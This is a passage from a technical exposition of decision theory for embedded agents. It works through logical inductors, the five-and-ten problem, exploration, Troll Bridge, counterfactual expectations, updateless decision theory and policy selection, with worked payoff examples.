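A commenter called Gurkenglas suggested a gentler remedy, in which the agent always gives each of its actions some probability, even an infinitely small one, and so never treats its own choice as settled. Garrabrant replied with a case in which an agent and its twin run the same program, each chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards any proof about its own action, but it can still prove that its twin takes the $5, so taking the $10 appears to yield nothing. Since the twins act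 alike, it can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If the program takes the $5 whenever it finds such a conflict, both twins take the $5, as the agent proved.

### Trying an action in order to learn about it

A commenter proposed something like having the market give "A_n = 10" a reasonable probability, for example by funding traders that keep its price above 2 cents. Eisenstat saw that this wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only when Emmy actually takes 10. A high price for "A_n = 10" costs the trader nothing on the days when she takes 5.

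Exploration makes Emmy take the $10 sometimes. In Garrabrant's version, she takes any action whose price is below a small number ε, and follows her usual rule if no price is that low. If ε is 0.02, then as long as the $5 looks better to her, "A_n = 10" is true exactly when its price is below 2 cents. It is then a self-referring sentence like χ_n, with p = 0.02, so its price tends to 2 cents and it is true on roughly 2 per cent of days. No efficient trader can predict which days these are.

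The rich trader now loses 90 cents a share about once every 50 days. If it has $1,000 and sells one share a day, its money lasts for about 1,111 losses, or 55,600 days. The price then moves to its correct value and Emmy switches to the $10. After that she explores by taking the $5, and by Garrabrant's result, the fraction of days she does so keeps returning to ε or below.

*Troll Bridge* (2019) treats the chicken rule and exploration as versions of one idea. An agent can take an action because it has proved that it won't, because the action's probability is 0, because that probability is below ε, or because a random device selects the action. The chicken rule ensures that the agent can reason about each action without contradiction, and exploration ensures that it has some experience of taking each one.

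When Emmy chooses between two banknotes, exploring 2 per cent of the time costs her an average of 10 cents a day. Exploration is more dangerous when one of her actions would destroy her. If she has a 1 per cent chance each day of exploring that action, she has about a 95 per cent chance of taking it within 300 days. Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that shuts itself off.

Garrabrant also considers an agent that almost certainly (with probability 1 − ε) never explores in the real world. It has a source of random numbers, and it learns by simulating worlds in which the numbers came out differently and it did explore. This works only if the environment doesn't also respond to what happens in those other worlds. He thinks this assumption fits badly with an embedded agent, whose surroundings may contain people or programs that simulate it too.

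### A predictor no stronger than the agent

By exploring, Emmy learns what happens when she takes an action in order to explore. This may differ from what happens when she takes the same action because she prefers it. For example, the two ways of choosing can take different amounts of computing time, and an observer may find one easier to predict than the other.

Garrabrant changes the payoff to show the effect. Emmy still gets the note she takes, and also gets 100 times the market's day-n price for "A_n = 5". Suppose a random device makes her explore on 2 per cent of days, when a fair coin decides which note she takes. The market can't predict which days she explores or how the coin lands. "A_n = 5" then costs 1 cent if she has settled on the $10 and 99 cents if she has settled on the $5.

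| Price of "A_n = 5" | Payoff for taking 5 | Payoff for taking 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.01 | $6 | $11 |
| $0.50 | $55 | $60 |
| $0.99 | $104 | $109 |

An agent that has settled on the $10 gets $11 on 99 per cent of days and $6 on the rest, an average of $10.95. An agent that has settled on the $5 gets $104 on 99 per cent of days and $109 on the rest, an average of $104.05.

Emmy nevertheless learns to take the $10. Suppose she starts with the habit of taking the $5. Whenever she explores by taking the $10, the market has already priced "A_n = 5" at 99 cents, so she gets $109 instead of $104. The traders that bet on $109 make money, the expected value of taking the $10 rises above that of taking the $5, and she switches. The price of "A_n = 5" then falls, which lowers her payoff for either note. But the $10 is worth $5 more at every price, so exploring never gives her a reason to switch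 back.

This case resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects a person to leave the small sum in an open box. Many philosophers think the person should take both sums, since the predictor has already acted. By the same reasoning, Emmy is right to take the $10 on any given day. But her habit of taking it costs her over $93 a day, and the market's prices reflect that habit.

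The result doesn't depend on logical induction. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of its actions from the rewards it receives. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal for an agent already following it. "Take the $5" isn't ratifiable here, because an agent that follows it can get $109 by taking the $10.

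A stronger predictor would remove the difficulty. If it could foresee when Emmy explores and what the coin decides, taking the $5 would bring $105 and taking the $10 would bring only $10, so exploring would teach her to prefer the $5. (Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns a strong predictor that lacks a single bit the agent knows, which raises the question of which day's beliefs to decide by.)

The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if Emmy's opponent is about as powerful as she is and tries to imitate her. The opponent estimates the probability that Emmy will cooperate, then cooperates with that probability. With the earlier payoffs, defecting gives Emmy $1 more than cooperating, whatever the estimate is.

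Suppose Emmy and her opponent both start out cooperating. The opponent can't predict when she will explore, so when she defects by chance she gets about $3 instead of $2, and she learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects too, so both end up with about $1. Emmy could have had about $2 a round, but exploration has taught her to reason as a causal decision theorist would. In each round the opponent's action is independent of whether she explores, so she never connects its switch to defection with her own.

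### Exploring less and less

If exploring at a constant rate is too costly, Emmy could explore less often over time, so that the share of days on which she explores approaches zero. Researchers took up this idea later in 2017. Suppose she tries the $10 on day n with probability 1/n. The expected number of trials in the first million days is only about 14, but it grows without limit. With a probability of 1/n^2, she would expect fewer than two trials ever, and the rich trader would still have money after them.

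Even at 1/n, the rich trader needs about 1,111 losses to run through $1,000, which would take a number of days with more than 480 digits.

Rare trials also make conditional prices less reliable. On day 1,000, "A_n = 10" should cost about a tenth of a cent, and an error of that size in the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" could move the conditional price from 1 to 0. The theorems on lists guarantee that such errors tend to zero, but not that they shrink faster than the price of the action.

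Exploring less often over time doesn't make exploration safe either. If the trials are independent and their expected number is infinite, Emmy will almost certainly try every action infinitely often, and a single trial of a fatal action would kill her. If the expected number is finite, she may avoid the fatal action but may also never learn about the good ones. Exploring less also doesn't help in the variant with the predictor. When she rarely explores, she gets about $105 when she takes the $5 and about $110 on the few occasions when she takes the $10.

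### The troll and the bridge

Eisenstat found an argument that the chicken rule can harm the agent that uses it. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and not crossing is worth 0, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

The agent's probabilities respect logic, so it assigns probability 1 to whatever arithmetic proves and 0 to whatever arithmetic refutes. Under its chicken rule, it takes any action that has probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and it does not cross if the expected values are equal. The troll counts the chicken rule as the bad reason for crossing. In the argument below, X is the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

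1. Suppose that arithmetic proves X. The agent's probabilities respect this proof, so crossing has an expected value of −10 and staying behind has one of 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its program crosses only if crossing has the higher expected value or has probability 0. Crossing has the lower expected value by step 1, so it must have probability 0.
3. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses for this reason, so the payoff is −10.
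4. Therefore, if arithmetic proves X, then X is true. This follows from the texts of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves X.

The agent is then certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it stays behind. It gives the gain of 10 no probability, and would stay behind even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. A cautious agent might reasonably worry that its logic is unsound and that it would cross for a bad reason, but it should be able to give this a small probability and decide that the gain is worth the risk. The proof prevents this by making the agent certain that crossing leads to the explosion, whatever it believed about its own soundness beforehand.

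In an earlier version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Refusing to cross is easier to defend in that version, because the agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Some readers find the reasoning sound in both versions. They argue that if this agent did cross, something must have gone wrong with it, and the troll would act. An outside observer could fairly infer this. In reply, the discussion of *Troll Bridge* compares the agent to a chess player who sees that he can force checkmate in four moves by putting his queen in danger. He reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so he had better not do it. He has used the move as evidence about himself before working out whether it is good.

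Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the program, such as what the agent does when the expected values are equal. If the agent crosses in a tie, step 2 fails. But the argument still holds if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a tie.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because a troll can also count crossing by chance as a bad reason. *Troll Bridge* claims, without giving the proof, that an agent using a logical inductor might cross the bridge safely for a long time, with a payoff of 10 each time, until market prices reflect the proof of X and the agent stops crossing.

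*Passing Troll Bridge* examines which markets this affects. If the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, the agent probably stops crossing. The original algorithm appears to allow the same failure, because a proof lets a small trader safely place a huge order that forces the price to match the proof.

A modified market can avoid this by limiting how many shares each trader may order. The price of X might stay low for a while even after a proof of it appeared, so step 1 no longer holds and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, since some efficient traders can exploit its slowness in accepting proofs, but it reportedly keeps every property in the original paper. The argument that its agent crosses is incomplete. It requires a rich trader that bets on crossing to outlast its opponents, which the author expects to follow from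 a result like the gambler's ruin theorem but hasn't proved.

Demski considers this solution unprincipled. A market that accepts proofs faster is better by the usual standards of belief, but here it would lead to a worse decision. He wants an agent that fully accepts what it has proved and crosses anyway.

### Separating what would happen from what is probable

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes giving the agent counterfactual expectations as well as conditional ones. A conditional expectation is what the agent expects on learning that it crosses. A counterfactual expectation, written C(U | cross), is what it thinks would happen if it crossed. The agent uses its counterfactual expectations to choose an action and doesn't calculate them from its conditional ones.

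This stops the argument at step 2. Suppose again that arithmetic proves X. The conditional expectation for crossing is then −10, but C(U | cross) can stay at 10, so the agent may cross because it expects to gain by it. The troll allows crossing for that reason, and the payoff is 10. A proof of X therefore no longer implies X, so Löb's theorem gives no proof of X. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two kinds of belief then differ only under the false supposition that arithmetic proves X.

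A troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, while agents that do wouldn't cross. No agent could then get across, so not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

If counterfactual beliefs don't have to follow from proofs, something else must constrain them. Demski compares the question to the early history of probability, where it helped to set aside which beliefs are correct and ask only which combinations of beliefs are coherent. He starts with one rule:

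if C(A | B) is true and B is true, then A is true.

A belief about what would happen if the agent crossed must match what happens when it crosses, so the agent can test the belief by crossing. Demski describes a theory with little more than this rule as permissive, because it allows almost any belief about actions the agent doesn't take. The theory has no chicken rule and no forced exploration.

The five-and-ten problem shows how weak the rule is. Suppose Emmy believes that she would get $5 by taking the $5 and nothing by taking the $10. She takes the $5 every day, which confirms the first belief and never tests the second, so her beliefs satisfy the rule.

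She has a reason to test the second belief only if she has some doubt about it and cares about later days. Suppose she gives it a 99 per cent chance of being right and a 1 per cent chance that the larger note is worth its full $10. Trying the note once brings an expected 10 cents instead of $5, so the test has an expected cost of $4.90. If the note turns out to be good, she gains $5 on every later day, so the expected gain is 5 cents per later day. The test is worthwhile if she has more than 98 later days and values them all equally.

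Demski prefers this kind of exploration because the agent can avoid any action it thinks might be disastrous. But an agent that believes a harmless action is disastrous will also avoid it, possibly forever. To guarantee that the agent learns, he expects to have to assume that its environment contains no traps and that the agent doesn't suspect any. He also suggests that a human supervisor could correct some of its beliefs about untaken actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead approach learning through bets on actions.

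### Which bets could correct a counterfactual belief

Demski rejects the permissive theory because he thinks a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Roughly, such an agent has two prices for the same bet on an action's results, so a bookmaker can buy at one and sell at the other. He concludes that the two expectations should be equal in any situation that really arises. According to Demski, Eisenstat favoured something like the permissive theory for some time before this argument persuaded him.

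A commenter on the post asks why an agent should care about a bookmaker who couldn't make these trades in the agent's environment. Demski accepts that this is a weakness, but replies that such arguments have often led to principles that people find attractive for other reasons. He adds that he would like to see a link to more practical standards.

He also tests the permissive theory on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor is perfect, and the agent faces the choice repeatedly. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. One group of traders treats the closed box's contents as unaffected by the choice, so it values taking that box alone at 10p dollars and taking both at 1 + 10p dollars. Another trader values the two choices at $10 and $1. This second trader is right about whichever choice the agent makes,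 so we would want market prices to converge to its valuations.

Suppose the first group is dominant and p is 0.5. The counterfactual price is then $5 for taking only the closed box and $6 for taking both. The other trader buys a share in taking only the closed box and sells a share in taking both. If the agent takes only the closed box and finds $10, the trader gains $5 on the share it bought. But the dominant traders now believe that taking both would have brought $11, so the share it sold rises to $11 and it loses $5. If the agent takes both boxes and gets $1, the trader loses $5 on the share it bought, which falls to 0, and gains $5 on the share it sold, which falls to $1. At these stakes, the trader breaks even whatever the agent does, although its prediction was correct each time.

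Ordinary conditional bets would let the trader win, because if the agent takes only the closed box, the bet on taking both is canceled and the trader keeps its $5 gain. So Newcomb's problem needs a market that cancels bets on actions the agent does not take. The same feature protects the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem. With such bets, an agent still has to try the other note before its traders can correct a false belief about that note.

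Demski therefore looks for a more restrictive theory, in which counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent gains experience. The theory can't include a rule that a proof of "if B, then A" settles what would happen if B were true, because a proof of X would then once again stop the agent from crossing. One of his ideas is a new kind of conditional share that the market trades directly. The share would pay if both A and B turned out to be true, and the buyer would get the price back if B were false.

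The conditional bets described earlier, which combine shares of "A and B" with shares of B, don't meet this need. Once arithmetic proves that B implies A, those two shares must have the same price, and the conditional price goes to 1. The price of the new share would have to depend on what happened in past cases of B, and a proof alone could not force it to 1. That price would therefore depart from the standard definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even when the probability of B is not zero.

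Demski hadn't constructed such a share when he wrote the post. He expected that an agent using it would still need a chicken rule, but he thought the rule would be harmless here. His reason was that the agent might also cross because its new shares gave crossing a high value, so step 2 would no longer show that it crossed for a bad reason. The agent's behaviour would still depend on how the market first divides wealth among its traders. If a rich trader bets against crossing from the start, the agent may not cross, and the trader's bets are then void.

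## Which day's beliefs to decide by

Emmy's decision rule uses the prices of day n, the latest she has. This seems the natural choice because by day n the traders have had more time to correct mistakes, the deductive process has listed more theorems, and a logical inductor's earlier prices defer to its later ones.

Waiting for better beliefs usually leads to better decisions too. Emmy declines the $2 ticket that pays $10 if a remote digit of pi is a 7 when the price of a 7 is 10 cents. If she waits until the deductive process has settled the digit, she has a one-in-ten chance of gaining $8, so waiting is worth 80 cents by her beliefs on the earlier day.

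This calculation assumes that Emmy's payoff depends only on the digit and what she does. Sometimes her payoff also depends on what someone thinks she would have done if the digit had been different. In those cases, her later beliefs are still more accurate, but she can lose a great deal by acting on them.

### A bit that the predictor lacks

Garrabrant's second obstacle is a problem of this kind. Each day a random process sets a bit, b, to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Emmy learns the bit by the time she acts. A predictor doesn't learn it until much later, but is otherwise far more powerful than she is and can work out exactly what her program would do given either value.

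Emmy again takes a $5 note or a $10 note. If b is 1, she also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that she takes the $5 when b is 0. If b is 0, she gets only the note. Leaving exploration aside, the predictor's probability is always 0 or 1, so she has four possible policies:

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take 10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
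| Always take 5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take 10 only if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take 10 only if b = 0 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

The third policy is the best, but an agent that decides by day n's prices follows the first. If b is 1, the reward depends on what Emmy would do if b were 0, which her present action can't change. If b is 0, there is no reward to win. Either way, she gets $5 more by taking the $10 note. Exploring confirms this, because whenever she tries the $5 she ends up $5 worse off than usual. The difficulty in the earlier variant was that the predictor was no stronger than the agent, but here Emmy misses the reward even though the predictor can foresee her exploration.

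The day before, when Emmy doesn't yet know the bit, she can predict all this. She expects $10, but would expect $57.50 if a device forced her to take the $5 whenever the bit was 0, so she would pay up to $47.50 to have the device installed. If the bit then turned out to be 0, she would want to remove the device, because it would cost her $5.

Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, meaning that the agent would prefer to replace its decision rule with another. He considers it a bad sign for any decision theory, partly because it makes the agent's behaviour hard to understand. If the agent can edit its program, it may end up using a different rule from the one its designers studied.

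He also argues that the problem is common, although his version looks contrived. Someone who declines to answer questions only when she has a secret gives the secret away by declining. She may therefore do better to decline even when she has nothing to hide, although people will find her a little rude. Similarly, if a poker player bets heavily only on strong hands, the others will fold. If he also bets on some weak hands, he may lose money on those but earn more on the strong ones.

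Some philosophers would deny that Emmy's wish to bind herself shows a fault in her reasoning. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Martín Soto, a commenter cited the standard theory of sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and makes only plans it will carry out. It would never plan to take the $5, so it is consistent over time. Another commenter replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself, if it could, before it learned the bit. Emmy would still get the same $10 a day if she were consistent in this way.

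### The updateless answer

When the bit is ordinary evidence, such as the result of a coin toss, updateless decision theory solves the problem. Emmy goes back to the probabilities she had before she learned the bit, compares the four policies, and follows the best one. She still learns the bit and uses it to choose which note to take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, stressed this in the discussion of Soto's post. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted.

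Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule as

π* = the policy π that maximizes E_p(u | "my policy is π"),

where u is the agent's utility and p is its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. Their main example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that has seen the coin land heads and updated on it can only lose by paying. By the prior, however, a policy of paying is worth an average of $45 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

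The rule chooses a whole policy at once because choosing each action separately can lead to a worse result. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets its first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. The experimenter tells it which occasion it is, so it has two different observations and could respond differently to each. If it assigns probability r to choosing red on the other occasion, red is worth an expected 5r dollars and green an expected 10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is above 2/3, and if this happens on both occasions, it gets $5 instead of $10.

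Demski and colleagues also prove that an agent following this rule never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how its program is written. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without one and so has the same expected utility.

The proof uses a fixed prior, so it doesn't cover an agent whose beliefs change because it has had more time to calculate. It suits an agent like Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's example. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he can work out the value of every policy before he starts, and he would learn nothing by thinking for longer.

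### When the coin is a calculation

Emmy's bit b might instead depend on a remote digit of pi, with b equal to 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the market prices "the digit is odd" at 50 cents on an early day but has settled the question by day n. On the early day, taking the $10 only if b is 1 still looks like the best policy. To follow it, Emmy must be updateless about a computation, which means keeping to the policy even after she works out that one of the two cases is mathematically impossible.

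It is much less clear how she could do this. An ordinary Bayesian gets its beliefs by conditioning a prior on evidence, so it can set the evidence aside and use the prior again. A logical inductor instead searches for new prices each day. Its first-day prices cover only a few sentences and may contradict one another, so they don't assign probabilities to a set of complete mathematical possibilities. The limiting prices do, but they assign zero probability to the digit being different.

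Garrabrant hoped to supply the missing prior with a "universal inductor", his term for a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose prices form a proper probability distribution every day. It can learn about arithmetic only when someone conditions those prices on arithmetical facts, so there is always an earlier state to go back to. *Universal Inductors* suggests that this would be a better framework for thinking about updatelessness.

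*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why the obvious design doesn't work. In that design, the agent lists the policies that assign an action to each possible set of proved facts, calculates the expected utility of each from the unconditioned prices, and applies the best one to the facts it has proved. This fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world, not about what a given computation will output. A short program can print every digit of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. A powerful universal inductor therefore favours the true digits even if it hasn't been given the axioms of arithmetic.

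If q is the probability that the digit is odd, the policy of taking the $10 only if b is 1 has an expected value of 110q + 5(1 − q), or 105q + 5, dollars. Always taking the $10 gets Emmy $10, so the policy is better only if q is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If the digit is even and the inductor assigns that a probability of 99 per cent, the policy is worth $6.05 and she rejects it.

Even with a suitable prior, it would still be unclear what the early agent should choose. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that an agent that only makes observations is as capable on its first day as it will ever be, so it can write a complete table of what to do in each case for its later selves to follow without thinking. An agent that also learns mathematics becomes more capable over time, and its early self can't list all the theorems it might one day prove. It has to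 choose a program to run later, which means giving control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand. The post compares this to people trying to keep a more capable AI system working on their behalf.

### Choosing the policy on an earlier day

Demski proposed a practical substitute in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). To make her decision for day n, Emmy first runs the market only as far as an earlier day, f(n), and uses those prices to choose a policy. She then runs the market on to day n and applies the policy to the new prices:

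π_n = the policy π that maximizes E_f(n)(U_n | "π_n = π")

A_n = π_n(P_n).

A policy here is a program that reads the prices of day n and outputs an action. One program takes the action with the highest conditional expected value, which was Emmy's original rule. Another takes the $10 if "b = 1" costs more than 50 cents and the $5 otherwise. In most of the cases Demski considers, a good policy is a simple program like these, because the day-n prices already incorporate the difficult reasoning.

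The list of policies has to grow slowly. If Emmy compares a thousand policies whose values the early market has estimated badly, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. A trader can correct this by betting that all the policies near the top are overvalued, but only if the list is short enough for the trader to check on day f(n). Demski expects some rate of growth to be slow enough, though he doesn't calculate it.

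Emmy also explores by occasionally choosing a policy that doesn't look best. The day-f(n) market can't predict when she will do this, but a predictor able to run the market past that day can. She therefore learns how such a predictor responds to each policy and to her exploring. Exploring also teaches her that the larger note in the five-and-ten problem is worth taking.

In Garrabrant's version of the hidden-bit problem, any f(n) earlier than n works, because the market doesn't receive the random bit until day n. In the version with a digit of pi, Emmy chooses the policy worth $57.50 as long as the market on day f(n) prices the policies correctly and has not yet settled the digit.

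Policy selection also helps against a predictor that is weaker than the agent. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the market only up to day g(n), which is earlier than n, and fills the closed box if the price of "Emmy takes only the closed box" is then at least 95 cents. By day n, Emmy can calculate what the predictor did, so if she decides by her latest beliefs, she takes both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the closed box empty.

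If f(n) is early enough compared with g(n), the predictor can calculate which policy Emmy has chosen. The early market's prices then predict that the closed box will be full if her policy is to take only that box, so she chooses that policy. With this predictor, she could do slightly better by taking only the closed box with a probability just above 95 per cent and both boxes otherwise.

### Too early and too late

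Suppose it is day 1,000, and the deductive process settled the digit of pi on day 600. If f(1,000) is 900, Emmy chooses her policy using the market's prices from day 900, which already reflect the answer. When the digit is even, her expected reward under those prices is zero, so she takes the $10. The predictor foresees this when it works out what she would do with an even digit, so she gets no reward when the digit is odd either, and she again ends up with $10 in both cases. If f(1,000) is 500, the price of "the digit is odd" is about 50 cents, and she chooses the better policy.

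If f(1,000) is 10, the market has used only ten traders and may have received hardly any relevant theorems. A rich trader could hold the price of "the digit is odd" at 1 cent, and Emmy would then reject the policy just as she would if the market had determined that the digit was even. The market's prices could also misrank the policies themselves, putting the one that brings an average of $7.50 first.

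Making f grow more slowly postpones sensible decisions. Suppose the market needs 100 days before it can price the policies reasonably well:

| f(n) | Day whose prices choose the policy on day 1,000,000 | First day on which Emmy chooses by day-100 prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n/2 | 500,000 | 200 |
| √n | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| log₂ n, rounded down | 19 | about 10^30 |

If the deductive process settles the digit for day n on day n/10, the first of these functions is always too late. The square root becomes early enough soon after day 100 and gives Emmy reasonable policies from day 10,000. But if the process can settle the digits by day n^(1/3), the square root is also too late. The logarithm would eventually be early enough, but Emmy would have to wait about 10^30 days for it to reach a competent market.

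Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that wants to be updateless about an easy calculation must use beliefs from before it could do that calculation, and those beliefs give weight to stranger possibilities. His results describe behavior in the limit and don't establish which f to use. He called policy selection a "dirty trick" that offers no insight, though he knew of no other trick that solved so many problems at once. When Paul Christiano asked how it differed from an existing version of updateless decision theory, Demski answered that policy selection has a precise definition and is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by f.

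For some problems, no choice of f is early enough. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. If the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists, it will choose to plant them. But if its deductive process starts with facts about its own code or with data from its senses, it may know from the first day that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant them.

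Troll Bridge has the opposite difficulty. A slow-growing f delays the day when the market used to choose the policy reflects the proof that crossing is bad, but that day eventually comes if f keeps growing. Demski offered this argument only as a sketch, and Christiano doubted that it worked.

### Demski's later criticism

By 2019 Demski thought the problem was more fundamental than the choice of f. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argues that thinking longer is a kind of updating, so a theory based on not updating has no natural account of how long to think. If the agent thinks only briefly, logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about the beliefs it relies on.

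Bad early beliefs would do less harm if they came with an accurate estimate of how bad they were. Emmy's list could include the policy "wait, and choose again with the prices of day 500", and Emmy would choose it if the early prices correctly reflected the market's ignorance. But a trader with undue influence over the price of a digit on day 10 may have as much influence over the prices used to evaluate waiting.

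Ideally, the early beliefs would already allow for everything that later calculations might show, so that a policy chosen using them would respond well to each result. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists this as an open problem called "very thin logical priors". The question is whether there is a prior over logical facts that is very easy to compute and performs well once the agent updates it on the results of computations. Demski reported in 2019 that nobody had found anything like it.

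His other criticism is about several agents that all choose their policies early. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits himself to going straight wins against anyone who waits to see what he does. If Emmy chooses her policy by the prices of day 100, a rival gains by committing himself on day 50, and she then has a reason to choose on day 49. Each step back leaves less time to decide, and the decision is more complicated because a policy has to cover every case. Demski describes the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision. If both drivers commit to going straight, they crash.

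He still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary evidence, but no longer about calculations. He was uncomfortable with this division because he suspected the two kinds of uncertainty can't be clearly separated.

### Proposals for drawing the line

A commenter on Soto's post was willing to accept an agent that updates on every calculation but not on its observations. The commenter argued that such an agent is never penalized for thinking clearly and still cooperates in the kinds of problem they expect to be common. It loses money when offered a bet like counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, but such offers should be rare. Soto replied that bargaining between agents can have the same structure as such a bet, and that an agent that updates on calculations may face others that don't and that try to exploit it.

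Richard Ngo suggested adding more stages to policy selection. The prices of day f(f(n)) would determine how the agent uses the prices of day f(n), and those would determine how it uses the prices of day n. Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning something too soon, but also more influence to a very early market whose prices lead to foolish choices. The designer still has to decide how fast f should grow.

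*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes that the later agent refer its question back to the early market, which may spend extra time on it only in proportion to the question's length. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so the market gets only slightly longer for the quadrillionth digit of pi than for the trillionth, and not nearly long enough to compute either. The agent therefore remains updateless about both. If the bet is instead on whether 206,892,346 is even, the answer is obvious from reading the number, so the agent should refuse to pay.

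An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions this way. The market has to set all its prices together, and on an early day it has priced very few sentences. The proposal sorts sentences by length and lets an order on a sentence depend only on current or earlier prices of sentences of the same length or shorter. The market can then compute a single price from finitely many others.

The drawback of this restriction is that traders can no longer use the price of a long sentence to correct the price of a shorter one. The early market's prices for extremely long sentences will also be useless, whatever the design. The proposal therefore has the later agent ignore any earlier version of itself that expects to be unaffected by the decision, and consult a more recent one. If this worked, it would replace a fixed f with an estimate of which earlier versions the decision affects. But a trader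 could bet a negligible sum and still set a price implying that the decision matters greatly to an early version. How to prevent this remains unsolved.

The discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* includes a more informal suggestion. An agent that has accepted a bet on a digit of pi might honour it until the day it would have learned the digit if nobody had offered the bet. To apply this rule, the agent has to know what it would have calculated in a situation that didn't occur.

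Demski's earlier post *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) also depends on counterfactuals. In it, he asks whether solving the problem of untaken actions would solve this one too, and he offers a substitute for updatelessness that assumes the agent can already reason reliably about what would have followed from a different strategy. His later proposal to separate counterfactual from conditional expectations doesn't supply that ability. He says in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that none of the ideas there deals with counterfactual mugging.

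None of these proposals gives a general rule for choosing f, and Soto argues that there can't be one. The chosen day can be too early, when the agent has learned too little, or too late, when it has learned too much. To tell which facts it would be better off not using, an agent must already have beliefs about the problems it will meet and who will be predicting it, so agents with different beliefs will choose different days. Soto thinks the useful question is which choices of f work well in the kind of world the agent is likely to inhabit.

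## Which earlier decisions count as the same decision

Whichever day's prices Emmy uses, traders set them by betting money that reflects their gains and losses on earlier sentences. The prices for today's decision therefore depend on which earlier cases the traders treat as similar. A decision can resemble several groups of earlier cases, and the outcomes may differ between groups.

### One day on two lists

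Suppose Emmy can take a $5 note or try a safe with a $10 note inside. A slow program determines each day whether the safe opens, and the deductive process lists the result by the next day, even if she didn't try. Today is day 1,000, the first day that is both a multiple of 10 and a perfect cube.

| Earlier days | Safe opened | Value of trying it today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiples of 10 | 90 of 99 | $9.09 |
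| Perfect cubes (1, 8, 27, ..., 729) | 1 of 9 | $1.11 |
| Both | no cases | unknown |

She should try the safe if today counts as a multiple of 10, but take the $5 if it counts as a cube. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. They often advise using the narrowest group that has enough cases, but here the narrowest group is empty.

In the long run, the theorems on lists resolve the conflict. The days that are both cubes and multiples of 10 (1,000, 8,000, 27,000 and so on) form an efficiently computable list. Suppose the safe opens on 30 per cent of these days, and no efficient formula can pick out days among them on which it opens more or less often. The price then tends to 30 cents along this list, by Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on pseudorandom lists, whatever happens on other multiples of 10. The theorem doesn't imply a conflicting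 price of 90 cents, because an efficient formula can pick out the cubes among the multiples of 10, so the wider list isn't pseudorandom with frequency 0.9.

But Emmy has to wait a long time for this. On day 1,331,000 she will have only ten earlier cases of the narrow kind. On day 1,000 she has none, and the price depends on how much money each trader has. A trader that bets on multiples of 10 has had 99 chances to make a profit, while one that bets on cubes has had nine. The first may well be richer, but that isn't evidence of whether today's safe behaves more like the safes on multiples of 10 or the safes on cubes.

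### Learning from earlier versions of the program

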